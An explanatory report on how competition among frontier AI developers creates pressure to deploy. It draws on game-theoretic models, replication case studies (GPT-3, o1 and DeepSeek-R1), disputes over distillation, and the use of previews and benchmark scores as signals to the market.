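# Race Dynamics in Frontier AI: How Breakthroughs and Demonstrations Become Pressure to Deploy

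## What a race to deploy is, and who is in it

In a race to deploy, companies release new artificial intelligence models (the large programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to customers earlier than each would if it had no rivals. The competitors are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Deploying a model means making it available to users outside the company that built it. An internal model is one that its developer has trained but not deployed, though the developer may already use it for its own work.

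Specialists rank this kind of competition among the most serious risks from AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 such risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics", their label for developers or states rapidly building and deploying systems to gain an advantage, tied for the highest expected severity over five years. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments carried on as before. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate fell to 10 percent or less, while those for dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks stayed above 10 percent. These figures are averages of opinion, and the definition the experts worked from already included the claim that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so their answers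 are not independent support for that claim.

### The developers and what they compete for

Five American-owned companies make up most of the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and is still privately held, valued at about $1.25 trillion according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. Anthropic, its closest competitor, makes the Claude models and listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, builds the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models and uses AI mostly to strengthen its advertising and social media business. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, merged with SpaceX in 2026. When SpaceX went public in June, it named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its key AI rivals.

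The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Both have released open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November 2026 essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The two estimates compare different groups, but both suggest that a leading developer has little time before a competitor catches up.

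Frontier AI companies compete most immediately for customers. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes the two companies competing for business buyers and for a place on the cloud platforms where those buyers shop. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Part of that share comes from existing customers moving to new versions, but a company that earns its money this way still has an obvious reason to avoid launching late.

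Companies in the race also compete for capital and staff, which are hard to separate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) treats going public as a contest, because the first company to raise public money would gain an edge in securing chips, data centers and talent. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) puts commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. The workforces are small by comparison. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

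Finally, the technical lead changes hands often. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve launches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, and 44 since the start of the year. The count includes small, cheap variants as well as flagship systems, so it shows how busy the market is but is little guide to how fast the best models improve.

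### Development speed and deployment date

People who talk about the pace of AI often conflate how fast a developer advances its capabilities with when it deploys a particular model, but a race can change either one without changing the other.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to launch it in June, after twelve weeks of safety tests. A rival launches a comparable model in April, and the company moves its own launch forward to early May. The model's capabilities have not changed since March, but it gets less testing than planned. Now suppose the company instead keeps its June date and responds to the rival by renting more computers to train its next model sooner. Customers notice no change, but the gap grows between what the company has internally and what it sells.

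Development and deployment can move at different speeds. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and Amodei announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The Associated Press account, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a slowdown in development. A CNN report on the same essay, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says instead that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although it also mentions that releases had continued in recent months. The Associated Press version better fits the passage of the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, which is about pretraining.

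Scripps News also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model internally for research on future models. Such a rule slows development without necessarily delaying any launch.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, then adds a lag during which a new capability earns nothing and stays hidden from the rival. The longer the lag, the harder it is for the firms to keep to a slow pace, because one can build a larger lead before the other can respond. A rule meant to slow a race by only postponing launches might therefore backfire, unless developers also had to disclose the capabilities they had not yet launched.

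NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also conceded that new models could develop so quickly that too little time remains to evaluate and safeguard them. Fast development therefore makes the decision to release a model harder even when no rival has acted.

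### From one launch to the next

When a rival has done something, the pressure travels along a chain of five steps:

1. **Demonstration.** A developer shows a new capability in public. It may do so with a prototype, a research result, a benchmark score, a preview or a finished product.
2. **Inference.** Rivals learn that the thing can be done. A demonstration considered only for this information is an existence proof. Rivals may also draw conclusions about the method, or about how far behind they are.
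3. **Market reaction.** Investors and customers start to expect the same from everyone else, and may move their money if they do not get it.
4. **Launch date.** A rival's managers bring a planned launch forward, or announce one that they had not planned.
5. **Next demonstration.** That launch shows the first developer, and all the others, something new, and the sequence starts again.

None of these steps follows automatically. A rival whose internal model already has the capability learns nothing about feasibility, though it may learn that customers want it. Investors may be unimpressed, and managers may feel strong pressure but have no model ready to launch. Pressure can also enter partway along, without any technical news. International Business Times, for example, suggested that Anthropic's stock market listing could by itself push SpaceX to show progress in AI.

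Managers who move a launch date are acting partly on what they expect others to do. One reason is what economists call first-mover advantage, the extra profit or position that a company gains by deploying before its rivals. A large advantage encourages preemption, in which a company acts earlier than it otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. It is not obvious how large the advantage is in AI. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, open models handled 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie. Customers who switch that readily offer little protection to either a first mover or a latecomer, so companies can still fear being late even where the reward for being early is small.

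The other idea is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two companies that each test for four weeks before a launch are in equilibrium if neither would gain by testing for eight weeks while the other kept to four. Both might still prefer that everyone test for eight. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good for anyone in it. When competition leads companies to deploy earlier or less safely than they would choose jointly, the result is usually called a race to the bottom.

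### Would a developer race alone?

How a race can be slowed depends largely on what a developer would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped. If it would keep racing, then racing is its best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Mutual promises to slow down are then worth very little, since each company gains by breaking its own. Something outside the market, such as a law or a large fine, would have to make racing less attractive. If instead the developer would stop too, racing is its best choice only when its rivals race. There are then two equilibria, one where everyone races and one where everyone holds back, and good evidence that the others have really slowed down may be enough to move developers from the first to the second.

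*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, shows that the size of the danger determines which situation the firms are in. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further progress, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The result assumes that both firms know the risk, but real developers disagree about it a good deal, so two companies in the same market may believe they are in different situations. It also assumes that firms care only about profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. To the extent that such a duty has force, it makes holding back easier to sustain.

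The answer can also depend on how far ahead one looks. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. But the risk builds up, and over the whole race two players who always choose it can end up worse off than two who never do. On the paper's figures, this happens once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent.

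In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even those who take the first situation for granted should reconsider. They write mainly about states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Racing stops being the dominant strategy, they say, once one counts the added risk of catastrophe and doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else. This is technically right, but only just, because racing never does worse than holding back in their revised ranking. Racing alone is exactly as good as mutual restraint, and racing against a racer is still better than being left behind. Their case therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation. They also argue that a party that races because it thinks a rival is bound to race may persuade the rival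 to start, and this point applies more easily to companies.

Developers' own statements lean toward the second situation. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei said that he would prefer that outcome but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei's preference is weak evidence, because a company with a dominant strategy to race can also wish that everybody would stop. Hassabis's answer is stronger evidence because it concerns what he would do once the others had stopped, though he gave up nothing by saying so when nobody expected them to stop.

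### How far the arms-race comparison goes

Writers on AI often borrow the language of military arms races, in which states build up their forces because each fears what the others will do with theirs. AI developers clearly have similar fears, some of them about states. WPXI reports that Amodei argues against a full stop partly because authoritarian countries must not build AI first. Like an arms race, the competition among AI companies has no agreed finish. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, names several things the companies might be racing toward, including AGI, talent, the best models and the best test scores. A company that reaches one of these has no reason to stop. A race to deploy can go on without a decisive prize, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do require a finish, which they define as a lead so great that its holder could dominate everyone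 else. In 2025 they doubted that anyone was in a race to AGI, partly because researchers still moved between laboratories and countries.

The comparison misleads in other respects. A new warship does nothing for the rival country's citizens, whereas AI customers benefit directly from the competition. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by TechCentral.ie. A developer can also withdraw a product or restrict who may use it; OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall parameters that people have downloaded. Knowledge spreads through those downloads, and also when a lagging developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. This spread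 makes a lead less valuable and gives the leader less time to be careful.

The rivals also do business with each other on a large scale. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google owns about 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic does well, even though Anthropic competes with Google's Gemini. These ties can intensify the rivalry. Anthropic owes its suppliers at least $417 billion regardless of how its business performs, TechCentral.ie reports, and it needs the revenue from new models to pay them.

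## How proof that something is possible speeds up imitators

Once one developer has shown a new capability, researchers at other companies know it can be built. They may also learn roughly which method works and what it costs, and each of these facts shortens their search.

Knowing that a goal is feasible mostly makes teams more persistent. A team that has failed four times at something nobody has ever done may reasonably conclude that it is impossible. After a rival succeeds, the team has reason to look for its own mistake. Even vague information about the method helps teams avoid dead ends. A company that hears only that a rival trained a much larger model can drop projects based on the assumption that size is unimportant. Information about cost helps managers decide how much to commit, because an experiment at a tenth of the necessary scale may fail and lead them to conclude wrongly that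 the method doesn't work.

Demonstrations differ in how much they reveal about how a result was achieved. Rivals learn little from a benchmark score except that the result is possible, while they can learn nearly everything from a detailed research paper. A deployed model falls in between, because its developer can keep the method secret but competitors can experiment with the model as customers.

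### Good news and bad news in a rival's success

A rival's success might discourage a company, because it has fallen behind, but might also encourage it by showing that the goal is achievable. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models these opposing effects. A research project's hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not yet succeeded. Firms in Choi's model do not know this rate. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls, but the firm also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi describes this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" and notes that earlier models had left it out.

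Suppose a company has not yet started a project that takes an average of either one year or ten, and it thinks the two are equally likely. It expects to need 5.5 years. If a rival succeeds within a year of starting, the probability that the project takes one year on average rises from 50 to about 87 percent, and the company's expected time falls to about 2.2 years.

A simpler example expresses both effects in money. An attempt costs 2. The company believes the goal has a 0.3 probability of being feasible and, if it is feasible, an attempt has a 0.6 probability of succeeding. The first company to succeed earns 10 and the second earns 4.

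- Before the rival's success, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8. That is less than it costs, so the company does not try.
- After the rival's success, the company knows that the goal is feasible but can only come second. An attempt is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the company tries.

The smaller prize alone would have cut the value of an attempt from 1.8 to 0.72, but certainty about feasibility more than makes up for this. A rival's success makes an attempt more valuable whenever the second prize, as a share of the first, is larger than the probability the company had given to feasibility. Here the share is 0.4 and the probability was 0.3. A company that had put feasibility at 0.5 would have tried anyway, and the rival's success would have lowered the value of its attempt from 3 to 2.4. Existence proofs therefore most encourage companies that doubted the goal was feasible, and they have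 little effect where the winner takes nearly everything. With a second prize of 3, the company in the example would stay out.

Failure has the opposite effect on beliefs. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that go without a success grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. In the example, a company that tried once and failed would lower its estimate of feasibility from 30 to about 15 percent, and a second attempt would be worth only 0.9. A rival's success would raise that value back to 2.4 if the company had failed through bad luck rather than lack of skill.

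The example does not explain why the rival tried first. With the same numbers, it would have stayed out too, so it must have been more optimistic or had lower costs. The most optimistic company in a field therefore pays to find out whether something is possible, and the others learn from the result. Choi suggests that the model may also help explain why firms shelve innovations, since showing a partial success might draw in a competitor that would otherwise have given up.

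### Matching GPT-3

Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace how models similar to GPT-3 spread. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta, which explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months and released OPT-175B in May 2022.

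Meta spent much less on OPT-175B than OpenAI had on GPT-3. Cottier estimates that computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Trial runs and preliminary experiments brought the totals to about $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people, while Meta's had 11. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times more efficient, but Meta's researchers could also use published insights and open-source software that did not exist when OpenAI started.

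Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but they seem not to have known how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve as they grow. For them, GPT-3 was close to a pure existence proof, because the demonstration changed little besides their beliefs.

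The dates alone are weaker evidence. Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it within about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how performance improves with more computing power and data. A rival that had only just found them would still have had to build the model, so publication probably saved DeepMind some time, though on these figures it saved months rather than years.

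### Matching o1

The second replication followed a demonstration that revealed much less. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after the preview, and AI-related stocks fell sharply within days.

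Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, a language model that the company had already trained. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model produced 16 answers. A program checked whether the final result was correct, or whether the code passed its tests, and gave each answer a reward *r*. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

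advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because nobody has to write out worked solutions, applying the method to many questions takes little human effort. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then trained the model further, mainly to make its output readable and to make it more useful for general tasks, and the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent.

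The $5.6 million usually quoted as DeepSeek's cost comes from its report on V3, the model that R1 builds on. It covers V3's final training but leaves out earlier research and experiments. For GPT-3, including that earlier work made the total about four times the cost of the final run. The $5.6 million figure is therefore a poor guide to what a company would have to spend to match o1 from scratch.

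It is hard to establish how much o1 helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers had published the training algorithm earlier in 2024, before OpenAI previewed o1, so they did not learn it from o1. They may have learned from the preview mainly that this line of research justified far more computing power, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

R1 also did not put DeepSeek in the lead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.8 and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2. OpenAI had announced o3, which scores 147.3, in December 2024, a month before R1's release.

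### Training on a rival's outputs

A deployed model shows followers what is possible, and they may also be able to train their own models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the model being trained is the student, while the one producing the outputs is the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1. Distilling a competitor's model requires access to its outputs, so a research result or an early preview can show that something is possible without giving followers anything to distil.

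Researchers were distilling o1 within about two months of its preview. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

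The disputes of 2026 began in February with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, a launch can start to help a competitor within a day. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice.

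The alleged campaigns differ too much in scale to support a single conclusion. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, so 150,000 exchanges would be a modest supplement, although a small set of very good answers can still be valuable. Thirteen million exchanges could contribute much more. Anthropic identified the companies from account data that outsiders cannot check. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome and has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

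NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese developers of distilling American models and describes this as the core of their strategy. It calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure omits the true cost of data taken from those models.

The advisory is less convincing about R1. Most of the models it lists as sources for R1 and V3, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek first released R1. They might have contributed to later versions, but they cannot explain how DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, and the list does not include o1. In DeepSeek's own account, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say the company did not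 intentionally add such text in the last phase of pretraining. That statement does not cover later stages of training.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK) notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support this.

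Both sides now accept that distillation happens but disagree about how much it contributes to Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said engineering, algorithms, data and model design also matter, The Straits Times reports. Distillation cannot transfer everything a leading model can do, and the developer of the student model still needs substantial computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company that only distils would struggle to take the lead, even though it can follow closely.

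### How far open-weight models lag

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is one way to measure how quickly a capability spreads beyond the companies that first had it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed one by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the capabilities index, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

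Epoch estimates the lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

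Epoch's test for whether an open model has caught up is generous because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under Epoch's rule, it might still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

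Other estimates of the lag range from three to about seven months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

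Epoch gives two reasons why its main estimate of how far open models lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so open models lag further behind the companies' internal models than behind the ones they sell. The estimate also does not separate imitation from independent progress. Some open-weight developers would eventually have reached the same scores without anyone to follow.

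### Why some demonstrations go unmatched

Proof of feasibility is not enough to guarantee that a well-publicized breakthrough will have a quick successor. GPT-4 did not have one among open-weight models. The version OpenAI released in March 2023 scores 126.0 on Epoch's index. Thirteen months later, Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, scored 121.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but imitators were clearly slower to catch up with GPT-4 than with o1.

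The obvious obstacle was computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much computation to train GPT-4 as the French company Mistral used to train Mixtral. Knowing that a model is possible doesn't reduce the computation needed to train it. If an attempt in the earlier example cost 5 instead of 2, the company would stay out even after its rival succeeded, because coming second would still be worth only 2.4. It would reconsider if the cost fell. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, well above the original GPT-4, and Epoch estimates that it used roughly a sixth of GPT-4's computation. By then developers had known for 21 months that a model as good as GPT-4 was possible, and better methods had made one affordable.

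EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's publication. Rethink Priorities identifies access to computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Proof that a model is possible therefore mostly speeds up companies that already have the resources to build one, which in 2020 meant DeepMind and Google.

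A follower can also match a benchmark long before it matches the product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, the leading open models of mid-2026, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the claim is broadly right, DeepSeek matched o1's kind of reasoning in four months, and open-weight developers needed about another year and a half to offer something that businesses would pay for in quantity.

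### What secrecy about the method can still do

OpenAI published GPT-3's method and kept o1's secret, yet the first strong follower came sooner after o1 than after GPT-3. These two cases cannot show that secrecy is useless, because DeepSeek had advantages that helped it follow o1 quickly. It already had a suitable algorithm, and it needed far less additional training than building a model from scratch would require. Still, hiding a method generally achieves less once the result is public.

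Suppose four methods look equally promising and, if the goal is feasible, exactly one of them works. A company tries them one at a time. As before, it initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the goal being feasible, unless a rival has already reached it.

| Methods that have failed so far | Belief that the goal is feasible, without a rival's success | Chance that the next method works, without a rival's success | Chance that the next method works, after a rival's success |
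|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 24% | 8% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Once a rival has succeeded, a company knows that some method works, so each failed attempt narrows the search. Without that proof, each failure makes the whole project look more hopeless, and the company may well stop or never begin. If there are four plausible methods, keeping the right one secret makes an imitator waste at most three attempts, and a rich enough company can try several at once. Secrecy would still protect a lead for a long time if there were hundreds of plausible methods, or if nobody outside the leading company had thought of the one that works.

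Developers can also make deployed models harder to learn from. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. According to anonymous sources, the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defenses were looser. One developer's secrecy therefore does less to slow imitators when a competitor sells a comparable model with weaker protection.

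Delaying the news of a success withholds the proof itself that such a model is possible. Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI published GPT-3 about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months. Both delays seem to have come partly from a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes they significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he did not estimate by how much. Until it publishes, a company also forgoes any customers and investment the news would have attracted.

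## Previews and benchmark scores as messages to the market

OpenAI and DeepMind kept quiet about GPT-3 and Gopher for some months. Since then, developers have often shown a capability months before they could sell it, a practice economists call preannouncement.

### Why companies show what they cannot yet sell

A preannouncement is most obviously aimed at customers who are about to buy from a rival. If they hear that a better model is four months away, they may wait, or sign a shorter contract with the rival. Previews also reach investors, who have to value an AI company largely on products that do not exist yet, and researchers who are deciding where to work. A company considering entering the market may decide against it if it expects to face the announced product by the time its own is ready.

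*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies markets in which a good is worth more to each user when more people use compatible goods. The existing users of an old product, its installed base, make it hard for a new one to get started, because the drawbacks of incompatibility fall mostly on early adopters. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". But newcomers can also rush to the new product and strand the people who bought the old one. A preannouncement can stop the old product's installed base from growing while a company finishes the new one.

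Suppose an old platform has 40 business users, and 10 more businesses choose a platform each month. A newcomer will launch a better platform in four months, and a business values the extra quality as much as having 60 fellow users. To keep things simple, businesses count only a platform's current users.

- If the newcomer says nothing, the old platform has 80 users on launch day. The better quality does not make up for a gap of 80, so customers keep choosing the old platform.
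- If the newcomer announces the product three months before launch and customers wait for it, the old platform stops at 50 users. The new product wins, and the 30 customers who waited join it.

The announcement alone determines which product succeeds. It also leaves 50 users on a platform that no one new joins, so customers as a whole may or may not be better off.

AI models fit this theory only partly. A business gains little from using the same model as other businesses, although it builds software and habits around the one it has. On a platform such as Vercel, where switching is easy, a customer can buy today's best model and move when the promised one arrives, so a preview gives that customer no reason to wait. A preview should be better at persuading a large company to wait if it is about to sign a multi-year contract. For developers that need tens of billions of dollars, investors and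 recruits are probably a more important audience than customers.

A preview also lets rivals start responding before launch. If a rival needs six months to match a capability once it knows about it, a company that launches without warning has the market to itself for six months. If the company shows the capability four months before launch, that lead shrinks to two months. If it shows the capability ten months before launch, the rival may launch first. A preview can also hurt the company's current sales, since some customers may wait for the next version.

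### When an announcement is credible

In Farrell and Saloner's model, buyers and sellers have the same information, so nobody can lie about a launch date. Later economists dropped this assumption to study vaporware, the software industry's name for products companies announce long before they can deliver them, if they ever do. When only the company knows its real launch date, some companies will announce a false one if customers are reasonably likely to believe it.

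Suppose a customer gets a benefit of 10 from buying a rival's model now. Waiting for the announced model brings her 16 if it arrives on time and 6 if it doesn't, so she should wait if she thinks the chance that it will arrive on time is above 40 percent. Suppose also that 30 percent of companies in this position can deliver on time, and that all of them announce. If every unready company announced too, she would put the chance at 30 percent and ignore the announcements. If only half of the unready companies announced, the chance would be about 46 percent and she would wait. Because honest companies have a record of delivering, bluffing works as long as fewer than about 64 percent of the unready companies try it.

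Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. An announcement is more believable when the company would suffer for being wrong, for example through contract penalties or the distrust of customers who buy again every few months. It is also more believable when it hurts sales of the company's current product, because a company with no new product coming would be foolish to hurt its own sales.

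Independent testing also helps. An outside tester can confirm what a model did on a particular day, but not when the company will sell it, at what price, or whether customers will get the same model.

### Gemini, Sora and o3

Google announced Gemini on December 6, 2023, with a video in which the model appeared to hold a spoken conversation about drawings and objects in front of a camera. Google had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage. The video's description said that Google had cut delays and shortened answers, but not that the conversation had never happened in that form. Google added a mid-sized version to its chatbot the same day and released the largest, Gemini Ultra, to customers two months later.

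Google also advertised a score of 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a procedure that sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4's came from a simpler one. With the simpler procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent.

The gap was much longer for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, at first gave access only to safety testers and a few artists and filmmakers, and released it to the public in December. In June, the Chinese company Kuaishou and the American companies Luma and Runway all released new video generators. Runway already sold one before the preview, so Sora did not create these competitors, but OpenAI had spent ten months advertising a kind of product that the public could get only from other companies.

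In December 2024, OpenAI published scores for its reasoning model o3. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 75.7 percent within the organizers' cost limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. The organizers ran the test themselves, which made the result credible. The launch plan, however, changed twice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested that o3 would follow soon after a smaller version due in January. In February he said that OpenAI would not release o3 separately, but in April it did.

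The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had previewed. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released version did worse on its test than the preview had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, became public only after o3 had set a record on it.

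These gaps do not prove that anyone meant to mislead. OpenAI spent part of the time before releasing Sora and o3 on safety testing, and a developer may misjudge how long it needs. Still, investors and rivals reacted to previews that differed from what customers later received.

### From research tests to public rankings

Researchers originally used benchmarks to compare methods on a fixed set of questions. Leaderboards turned the results into a ranking that anyone could read, which is convenient for buyers who face dozens of new models a year. Leaderboards also gave companies a reason to care about the ranking for its own sake.

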